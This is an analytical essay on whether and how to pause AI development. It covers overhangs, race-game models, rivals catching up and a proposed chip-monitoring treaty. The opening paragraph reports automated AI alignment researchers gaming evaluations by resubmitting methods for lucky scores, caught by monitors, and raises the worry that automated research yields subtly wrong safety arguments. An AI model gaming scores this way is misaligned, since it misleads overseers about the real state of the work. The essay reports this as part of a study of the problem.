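How much this matters for catastrophe is less clear. The experiment worked because somebody had already built a test for each fault. When a fault is rare or unknown, an automated researcher has no test to measure its progress against. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear mainly when AI works on a task for days. Each experiment would then be slow, so they worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these cases,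 but the automated researchers weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious problem. Even automated researchers that aren't trying to sabotage the work may produce convincing safety arguments with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then go on to the next system, wrongly believing they had made it safe. The extra year would lower the estimated risk but not the actual risk. This seems most likely on questions whose answers are hard to check, which are also the questions where an extra year of human thought might be most useful.

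### Whether an early pause uses up a later one

A company a few months ahead of its rivals can slow down for only about that long before it loses its lead. Grace accepts that, if such a limit exists, it might be better to save the slowing for later. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone keeps its lead for about 12 months. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months barely changes this, presumably because the model fixes the follower's catch-up time at 12 months in both cases.

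Some ways of slowing down use up less of the lead than others. *Slowing AI* compares a temporary ban on training runs of more than 10^25 calculations with making computing power more expensive. The ban would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up, but more expensive computing power would slow all companies about equally. Someone who wants to keep a later pause possible should therefore prefer measures that slow every company.

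A critic of Davidson's position asks why there should be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and create the institutions that a later one would need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this some support. It predicts that the infrastructure for a halt of years or decades will not be ready immediately, and it treats a short pause as a way to gain time to build it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* mentions a similar proposal, to pause only until the government has set up a regulator.

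The same critic doubts that extra time late in AI development will be so valuable for every problem. Companies train AI mostly on tasks with plenty of data and quick feedback, so it may become very good at mathematics, programming and persuading people long before it is any good at philosophy or long-term strategy. During a late pause, researchers would then have powerful AI help, but on the wrong problems. An early pause could give them time to correct this imbalance. Davidson replies that AI has been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far, and that progress in them requires only thought, whereas much of science has to wait for experiments. Neither view has much evidence behind it, but the critic's worry fits what the automated researchers could and couldn't do.

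Davidson agrees that a pause today might make later ones more likely, but he also fears that people would see nothing useful come of it and refuse to pause again. Which of these happens seems to depend on how people use the time. Governments that spent six months learning to inspect data centres would keep that ability afterwards, but if companies only stopped training for six months and then resumed, sceptics could cite the pause as an example of one that achieved nothing.

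An early pause could also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says there is a considerable chance that society would impose an open-ended ban, even if supporters wanted a brief one. Grace finds the fear that research would never restart so strange that she suspects she has missed part of the reasoning. She could be right that a permanent ban is unlikely, but on the person-affecting view a thirty-year ban would be bad enough. One of her own examples shows that restrictions can last for decades: American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

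### Short timelines with gradual progress

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thinks the time just before human-level AI arrives is valuable, but in 2023 he drew a different conclusion from this. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. On this view, it would be good for human-level AI to arrive soon, and slowing down early could be a mistake.

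Two outsiders who were not fully persuaded made the best case they could for accepting an earlier start to get a longer takeoff. On this view, a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one because people can respond to each new ability before the next appears, and developers can use each generation of AI to help align its successor. A gradual takeoff is also more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a handful of companies could build it, all Western at the time, and most took the risks seriously, so they might agree to slow down together. There would also be less of an overhang, the stock of unused computing power that could make progress jump. Since a month during takeoff matters more than a month before it, the world should accept the earlier start.

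They conceded that a late and gradual takeoff would be safer still, since it would give people just as much time near the end and more time beforehand. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that delay makes a gradual takeoff less likely. Developers should delay AI for ten years if they could do so without changing the takeoff.

In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader of the essay objected that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase the computing power they used, so AGI arriving then would have come with a large overhang. Another pointed out that Altman had since tried to raise money to make more AI chips, which is odd for someone worried about an overhang. A third thought that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies and made it harder for them to cooperate. In another discussion, a critic objected that takeoff speed depends mostly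 on the technology, so OpenAI could bring AGI forward and still not get the gradual takeoff it wanted.

The evidence since then is mixed. Several leading companies supported Amodei's call for pacing, which fits the prediction that they would find it easier to cooperate when AGI seemed near, though supporting a call is much easier than slowing down. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes a gradual takeoff look less likely.

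In the same essay, Altman wrote that efforts to build AGI will probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. His argument is therefore about when to slow down, and what it supports changes as AGI gets closer. In 2023 it was a reason to keep going. For someone who now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, it supports a slowdown, because the valuable period has nearly begun. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 could still use it to oppose a slowdown.

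### When arrival is too close

The link between short timelines and slowing can also fail because very short timelines may leave no time to organise a slowdown. One supporter of a pause guessed that companies, national governments and international bodies would need about three years to agree on a stable one, and three years was also his earliest estimate for when AI would make a pause necessary. He concluded that preparations should start at once, even if the pause itself should come later.

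*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formally models a similar problem. A developer wants to keep risk below a ceiling and finish before a rival does. A pause serves both aims only if it starts before the risk passes the ceiling, lasts long enough for safety research to make further development acceptable, and ends before the rival catches up. In one scenario, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research, but the developer's lead is only 12 months, so no pause of this kind can meet both aims. For the type of pause in the model, the best length is either zero or the developer's entire lead.

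People with short timelines, then, may have the most to gain from a delay but the least chance of getting one. That low chance is not in itself a reason to oppose delay, because most of the harm from delay occurs only if it happens, so the break-even for a year of actual delay stays the same. The low chance matters more for deciding how much effort a campaign is worth and whether a failed attempt would do damage, such as by slowing only the most careful company.

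Grace thinks people exaggerate how hard slowing down would be. She says people have held back nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and other technologies because of worries about safety or ethics, in some cases giving up a lot to do so. She also says that technologies often make slow progress without anyone opposing them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Some people object that regulators don't understand AI, but she answers that they wouldn't need to, because clumsy rules are enough to slow things down. She guesses that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would be enough to produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this.

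Her historical cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that anyone could arrange it by 2028, because most of those restrictions developed over years and none had to stop an industry investing on this scale. Persuading ten people would be much quicker, but it is unclear whether they would hold back while others didn't.

A short timeline can even seem like a reason to go faster, because if somebody is about to build human-level AI, it had better be us. Grace answers this argument with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and either can pay one unit to build a dangerous technology. If only one builds it, that player takes everything the other has, but if anyone builds it, there is some chance that both lose everything. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both holding back is a stable outcome. With her payoffs,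 a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace says her numbers are made up, but in the game the best choice depends on the chance of disaster and not on when the technology arrives.

### Is it the date or the risk?

People with short timelines often also think AI is very dangerous. When one of them calls for a pause, it is easy to assume the reason is their timeline when it is actually their estimate of the risk.

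The illustrative curve can separate the effect of the timeline from that of the starting risk. Suppose one person expects human-level AI in three years and puts the starting risk at 10%, while another expects it in twenty years and puts the starting risk at 60%. A year's delay lowers the risk by about 0.5 percentage points for the first person and 1.0 for the second. If a year's delay has to lower the risk by 0.75 points to break even, only the second person should want to slow down, which is the opposite of what their timelines alone would suggest.

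One participant in an online debate put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50%. He gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow, and a 90% chance that humans would then lose control. Together these imply about a 40% chance that humans lose control of the future within twenty years, and he supports a permanent halt. A ten-year median is not especially short by current standards. His support for a halt seems to come mostly from the 90% chance he gives to losing control, which reflects his belief that alignment is a fairy tale. Someone with the same timeline who was confident that alignment would be solved would have no reason to agree with him.

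Another forum writer suspects that the remaining disagreement is about when AI will transform the world rather than when AGI will arrive. He thinks many people who are relaxed about AI now expect AGI within a few years but expect it to change the real world only very slowly. A survey that asked only for the date of human-level AI would group them with the most worried researchers, and short timelines would appear unrelated to wanting to slow down.

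If the argument is correct, however, a near date is one cause of high risk, because it leaves less time for safety work. The connection between short timelines and high risk estimates is therefore not entirely a distraction. Someone who raised her risk estimate from 10% to 25% after moving her expected date for human-level AI from 2045 to 2029 would be following the argument's first three steps. An interviewer could check whether the date matters to someone's view by asking for the chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives in 2029 and the chance if it arrives in 2060. Widely different answers would show that it does. Someone who answered 40% to both might still want AI stopped, but for reasons that have little to do with when it arrives.

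## Whether progress catches up after a delay

A one-year halt in training would probably delay human-level AI by less than a year, because developers would end the halt with better methods and more computing power than they had at the start. The first models they trained afterwards could be much more capable than the last ones they trained before. Opponents of a pause often cite this overhang as a reason against one. Its size depends mostly on which work the pause allows to continue.

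### What builds up during a pause

Chip makers keep producing chips that do more calculations per dollar, so the same budget buys a bigger training run a year later. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, which give the same ability with fewer calculations. And unless something stops them, companies keep raising money and filling data centres with chips, which they can use for training as soon as the pause ends.

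| Kind of slowdown | Cheaper chips | More money and data centres | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on release | Continue | Continue, with less revenue | Continue |
| Halt to training above a threshold | Continue | Continue if investors expect the halt to end | Continue in smaller experiments |
| Cap on the growth of computing power | Continue, perhaps more slowly | Stop | Slow down if researchers need more chips |
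| Limit on AI doing AI research | Continue | Continue | Slow to the pace people can manage |

A hold on release creates no overhang inside the company, because training continues, but customers see a jump when the hold ends. A halt to large training runs would let most of a company's research continue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. A size threshold for the halt would also stop some of the larger experiments, but the halt would free chips for more small ones.

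*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter plan. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Under his plan, governments would ban training above a computing threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. He thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a ban on training runs above 10^25 calculations would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed nine times that many when the ban began. The plan lets the stock of chips grow, because people could keep using them to run existing models, so lifting the ban would still release an overhang.

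### How a one-year pause becomes a half-year delay

Suppose, for illustration, that in a normal year companies use five times as much computing power to train their best models as the year before, and better algorithms make each calculation three times as effective. Together these increase the effective computing power used in training by a factor of 15.

Now suppose governments halt frontier training for a year and companies stop expanding. Algorithms still improve threefold, and chips get cheaper, so the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing power. Together, these gains multiply the effective computing power per dollar by 4.2, and companies get the full increase in their first large training run after the pause.

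Since these gains multiply from year to year, we can compare them using logarithms. A factor of 4.2 equals ln 4.2 / ln 15, or about 0.53, of a normal year's progress, so the pause has delayed progress by about 0.47 years, or between five and six months.

| What happens during the one-year pause | Gain waiting at the end | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research continues, companies stop expanding | 4.2 | 5.6 months |
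| Research continues, data centres grow as usual | 15 | None |
| Companies stop expanding, and algorithms improve only 1.5 times because experiments are scarce | 2.1 | 8.7 months |
| Companies stop expanding, and research stops | 1.4 | 10.5 months |

A twelve-month pause could delay progress by almost a year or not at all. If companies know when the pause will end, they have good reason to keep building data centres, and the pause then achieves very little. A regulator could prevent this by letting training runs grow only fivefold a year after the pause, starting from their pre-pause size. The threefold gain from algorithms would still arrive all at once when the pause ended, but the delay would be about seven months no matter how many chips companies had stockpiled.

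Longer pauses lead to bigger jumps in progress when they end. At the rates in the table's first row, a five-year halt would delay progress by a little over two years, and almost three years' worth of progress would then arrive at once.

### How fast each part is growing

Training compute is the easier part to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, estimates that it grows about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI estimates growth of four to five times a year since 2010, but there is little public data on models released since 2024.

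The total stock of AI chips is growing by about 3.3 times a year, according to another Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If companies' chip stocks grew that fast during the pause in the example, the delay would be less than two months. Spending shows no sign that companies are stopping building. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

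Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the efficiency of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, triples each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a main estimate of six times a year. The paper's direct search for newer models that matched older ones with less computing power gave a central figure of ten and a range from 2 to 400. Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he suggests it could easily change.

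The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of ability, the author measured how quickly the lowest computing power used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

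In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic called the method unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. He also argued that two models whose developers had used a lot of computing power inefficiently distorted the results, but he dropped this objection when the author excluded them and still got a median of 16. The critic's own forecast for the next year was a fall of about 13 times, which is close to that median.

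MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached, sometimes by training on the leader's outputs, rather than how quickly the leaders improve. In a pause, the leaders' rate determines the size of the jump, and the catch-up rate determines how many other companies reach the old frontier while the leaders wait. McAleese has a similar worry about cheap hardware, which could let small teams without safety staff build superintelligence. He suggests slowing hardware progress to keep the number of developers small.

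At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same. If that rate holds in both normal and paused years, the delay in the example is about seven months. It is four months if the factor is ten, and a little over three months if it is twenty. The delay depends less on this rate than on what companies do with their data centres.

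### Whether algorithms improve without more computing power

The example treats algorithms and computing power as separate, but some algorithmic progress may depend on larger training runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without some of the main inventions of recent years. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, even after adding inventions they had not tested. An earlier paper had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

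Most of the rest seems to come from inventions that help more in larger training runs. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically.

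If they are right, much of what looked like steady invention came from larger training runs, and a pause that stops growth in computing power also stops those gains. In the extreme case where all algorithmic progress comes with scale, the one-year pause in the example delays progress by nine and a half months. But if companies keep building data centres during the pause, the gains arrive with the new chips and the delay is still zero.

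This evidence is suggestive, but the largest experiments used about 10^18 calculations, and the conclusion is about models trained with 100,000 times as many. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does, and a training halt would not stop companies from improving their data.

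Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the rate of algorithmic progress depends only on this computing power and on how much harder new ideas have become to find. Under this assumption, which they chose partly to keep the model simple, progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding chips for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips was inconclusive.

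AI could supply the extra researchers, and if it did the work well enough, algorithms might improve faster during a pause than before it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers' reports of how much Claude helps them imply about 9%, which is probably an overestimate. However, the figure seems to be rising, and the calculation is rough.

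METR tested this more directly in July 2026 by having AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while money spent on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. This suggests that today's AI would use up the easy improvements early in a pause. A long pause might still change what researchers look for. Companies whose training runs keep growing have little reason to seek methods that work best on small runs, but they would have a strong reason if their chips were limited for years.

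### What happened in other fields

If overhangs were common, we would expect to see them in other technologies that stopped and restarted. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, followed by a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. The search found no good example.

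Land speed records came closest to catching up with their old trend after a delay. They stalled when the Second World War began in 1939, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, drivers broke the record repeatedly for two years. The record still fell a little short of its old trend, and another pause followed. Few people were spending much money on breaking the record, so a better-funded sport might have tried jet engines sooner.

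Optical cables show the expected curve almost perfectly, but their progress paused for a technical reason. The next generation needed three changes at once, while most earlier ones needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced exhausted ones. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was a real ban that lawmakers later reversed, and industry elsewhere kept advancing while it was in force. There are no good figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

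AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of overhangs. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field that might face another one. A field's main input may also improve more slowly if the field is a major buyer of it. AI chips, for example, might improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them. Nuclear power has fallen far behind its earlier trend. Building costs were dropping in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules tightened. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels, but nobody expects the million-fold saving that the old trend would imply by now.

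The study is a good reason not to assume that AI would catch up fully, but its several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of the technologies never had a pause imposed from outside. AI Impacts doesn't count how many did. A reader objected on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains a frontier model. AI companies also have far more money than the builders of racing cars, and would be under much more pressure to use any advantage that had built up.

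Two halts in biology resemble an AI pause more closely because safety concerns prompted them. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar conference of 1975. Authorities later relaxed some of them, but AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than before 1974. The field advanced quickly anyway. Scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. But the technique was only about two years old when the halt began, so there is no earlier trend to compare this progress with.

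The other halt, which was slower to end, began in October 2014, when the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 but required a special review of new proposals for such experiments, and by early 2019 two bird flu projects had approval to resume. Tools for reading and writing DNA kept getting cheaper during the pause, which could have created an overhang. We have no good measure of how fast this research moved before and after the pause, but it restarted cautiously, with no apparent burst of catching up. In both cases the rules that followed the halt probably mattered more than the halt itself, so an AI pause that ended with new safety rules might have a more lasting effect than one that simply expired.

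### How the arrival date changes the answer

Catching up reduces both the harm and the benefit of a pause. If a year's halt delays human-level AI by only 0.47 years, people lose about half as much from waiting, but safety researchers gain only about half a year. For someone who counts only people alive now and expects AI to prevent nearly all deaths, the break-even falls from 0.75 to about 0.35 percentage points. The main new danger is the jump in progress after the pause, since people would then have less time to put technical and social safeguards in place, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

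A jump is more dangerous when human-level AI is near, because developers could skip the systems they most need to study. In the example, the first large training run after the pause contains about six months of normal progress. If human-level AI was three months away when the pause began, it could arrive in that first run. The pause would have delayed it by nine months, longer than in the basic case, but nobody would have trained the intermediate models that might have shown how it could go wrong. The same jump would matter much less if human-level AI was twenty years away.

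A pause may still be worthwhile when human-level AI is near. On the invented risk curve that starts at 30% and halves about every ten years, a delay of 0.47 years lowers the risk by about 0.76 percentage points if human-level AI is three years away. The jump would have to add about 0.4 points of risk to make the pause not worthwhile for people alive now. It might add that much, but nobody has measured it, and developers could make the jump smaller by increasing the size of their training runs in steps.

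If human-level AI is far off, the delay from a pause may largely disappear before it arrives. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the state of the art depends on all research done so far, that research effort grows by 10% a year, and that a pause eliminates one year of it. If effort then returns to its old path, the field is a year behind when the pause ends. Twenty years after the pause began, the missing work is about 1.5% of the total and the field is about two months behind, even without extra research to make up the loss.

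Computing power may also catch up after a pause. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending every year for decades, because the economy isn't big enough. If spending would otherwise reach that limit in the 2030s, a pause in 2027 would delay that but make little difference to how much computing power companies can afford in 2050.

All of this assumes that the industry returns to its old path after a delay. The nuclear power industry didn't, and a ban that permanently drove investors and researchers away from AI could postpone human-level AI by much longer than the ban lasted. If human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2055, a six-month halt with a fixed end date would probably make almost no difference to when it arrives, but an open-ended ban could delay it by decades.

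## Whether rivals would slow down too

A company or country that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and its pause delays human-level AI only until that rival catches up. A joint slowdown avoids this problem, but each participant has to believe that the others are really slowing down.

### How long a leader can stop alone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The economist Li Gan also uses a six-month gap between a leading country and its follower in *Agreements Have a Clock*, but takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Neither figure is a new measurement, and the gap between American and Chinese models may have changed since 2025.

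In Gan's model, a leader that pauses alone keeps its lead for 12 months, although the follower starts only six months behind. For both figures to hold, the follower must at first get about 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

In the same model, when the follower races, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader mostly towards the end, so the follower can catch up when AI is most capable. Gan also assumes that the follower learns only half as much as the leader from safety research, so the effect would probably be weaker between equally careful rivals.

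### The basic race game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

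The table gives a country's own payoff when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. These numbers are purely illustrative.

| Cost of the danger | Own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the danger's harm to each country, c, is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 6 each they get from mutual restraint to the 5 each they get from mutual acceleration. When c is 3, each does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game, so mutual restraint is stable if they trust each other. The game changes from the first kind to the second when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. Mutual acceleration is stable however large c is, because once one country accelerates,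 the other suffers the harm anyway.

The arrival date matters if the countries choose each year, until AGI arrives, whether to hold back or race. Suppose they agree to hold back, and if either breaks the deal, both race from then on. This threat deters cheating only if there will probably be time to carry it out before AGI arrives. For example, suppose the danger counts as a loss of 1, and each country gains 0.5 a year while both hold back, 0.4 while both race, and 0.7 in a year when it races alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, keeping the deal is worth 10.5 and cheating is worth 9.1. If the yearly chance is 60%, keeping the deal is worth 6.3 and cheating is worth 6.6.

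A later arrival of human-level AI makes the deal easier to keep here only because, until then, both countries do worse if they both race than if they both hold back. If faster progress made both countries richer each year, a later arrival could make the deal harder to keep.

Companies face a similar choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the leader eventually stops to wait for safety research even though its rival is catching up.

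A selfish company might therefore pause alone if it thought the danger was great enough. Secrecy makes this less likely, because the longer a company can hide a new model before deploying it, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. The leading AI companies do keep new models hidden before deploying them.

### When a moratorium serves each state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state improves its odds of winning if it races while the other pauses.

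If the harm from a catastrophe (C) is low, both states race. If C is higher, each prefers to pause as long as the other does, and if it is higher still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races to overtake it. For evenly matched states, with the value of winning (W) set at 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas show that a joint moratorium becomes stable at a C of 1.6, when a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each state pauses regardless of the other once C reaches 8.9.

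The Laggard is harder to persuade to pause. If the Frontrunner is almost sure to win whenever both make the same choice, it has no reason to break a joint pause, but the Laggard will break one unless C is at least 4.2.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% assumption on surveys of AI researchers. The table applies their model to evenly matched states with other beliefs about the risk, keeping the speed advantage from racing fixed.

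| Believed chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | C needed for a stable joint pause | C needed for a state to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the paper's formula, a lower risk also means a smaller speed advantage, so a joint pause at 5% risk needs a C of only 2.9. This link between risk and speed makes sense if states reduce risk by doing more safety work, which slows them down, but it makes less sense if two governments disagree about how dangerous the same race is. In that case, to prefer a joint pause, a government that puts the risk at 1% would have to think a catastrophe more than twenty times as bad, relative to winning, as a government that puts it at 15% would.

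The model's weakest assumption is that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk, and the two are equally likely to be the one that does. This describes a race without risk, whereas under a real moratorium nobody would build superintelligence while it lasted.

To test how much this matters, we can replace the careful race with the status quo and value the status quo between 0 (as bad as losing safely) and 1 (as good as winning safely). The threshold for a stable joint pause stays at 1.6 if the status quo is worth 0.5, but rises to 5.7 if it is worth 0. Above about 0.7, the pause is stable even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing. A government content with today's balance of power would accept a moratorium even if it feared AI only a little, while one that expected to decline without superintelligence would have to fear AI much more.

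*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, avoids the problem by assuming that nothing happens if nobody builds the AI. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable once the rivals believe the risk of doom is at least 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. One reader noted that leaders may value winning more than these ratios suggest, since superintelligence might save them from dying of old age.

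Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger are moving in the right direction, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

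### A proposed agreement and how to check it

Even when both states prefer a joint pause, each has to know that the other is keeping to it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement with this in mind. The United States and China would lead it, other countries would join, and it would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

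The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. Some models that companies have already released exceeded the 10^24 limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train new ones of that size.

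Governments would enforce these limits mainly by controlling chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip did about 10^15 useful calculations a second, a secret cluster of that size would need about two years to complete a run of 10^24 calculations.

Governments would find the chips companies already own by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips so they could check whether anyone was using them to train new models. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

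Like Barnett's later plan, the agreement would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It still looks much harder than monitoring chips, since data centres use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to detect than a researcher working on a new idea.

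They concede that restricting research is normally bad, but they argue that better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on chips. If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Another advance like the transformer, which alone was worth about two years of normal progress, could also come with little warning.

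They also concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the monitoring. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter parts later. A deal between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up.

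### How rivalry has worked in practice

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone if its safeguards were inadequate. The change fits the race games, in which a state or company stops alone only if it thinks the danger is very great. An industry-wide slowdown, which Amodei called for in September, would disadvantage Anthropic less than stopping alone. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics worry that government intervention would mostly protect the leading companies.

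When President Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading country should be easier to persuade to slow down. Trump's reluctance suggests he considers the risk lower, or the value of winning higher, than they do.

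At that meeting, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI, with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese statement uses "AI".

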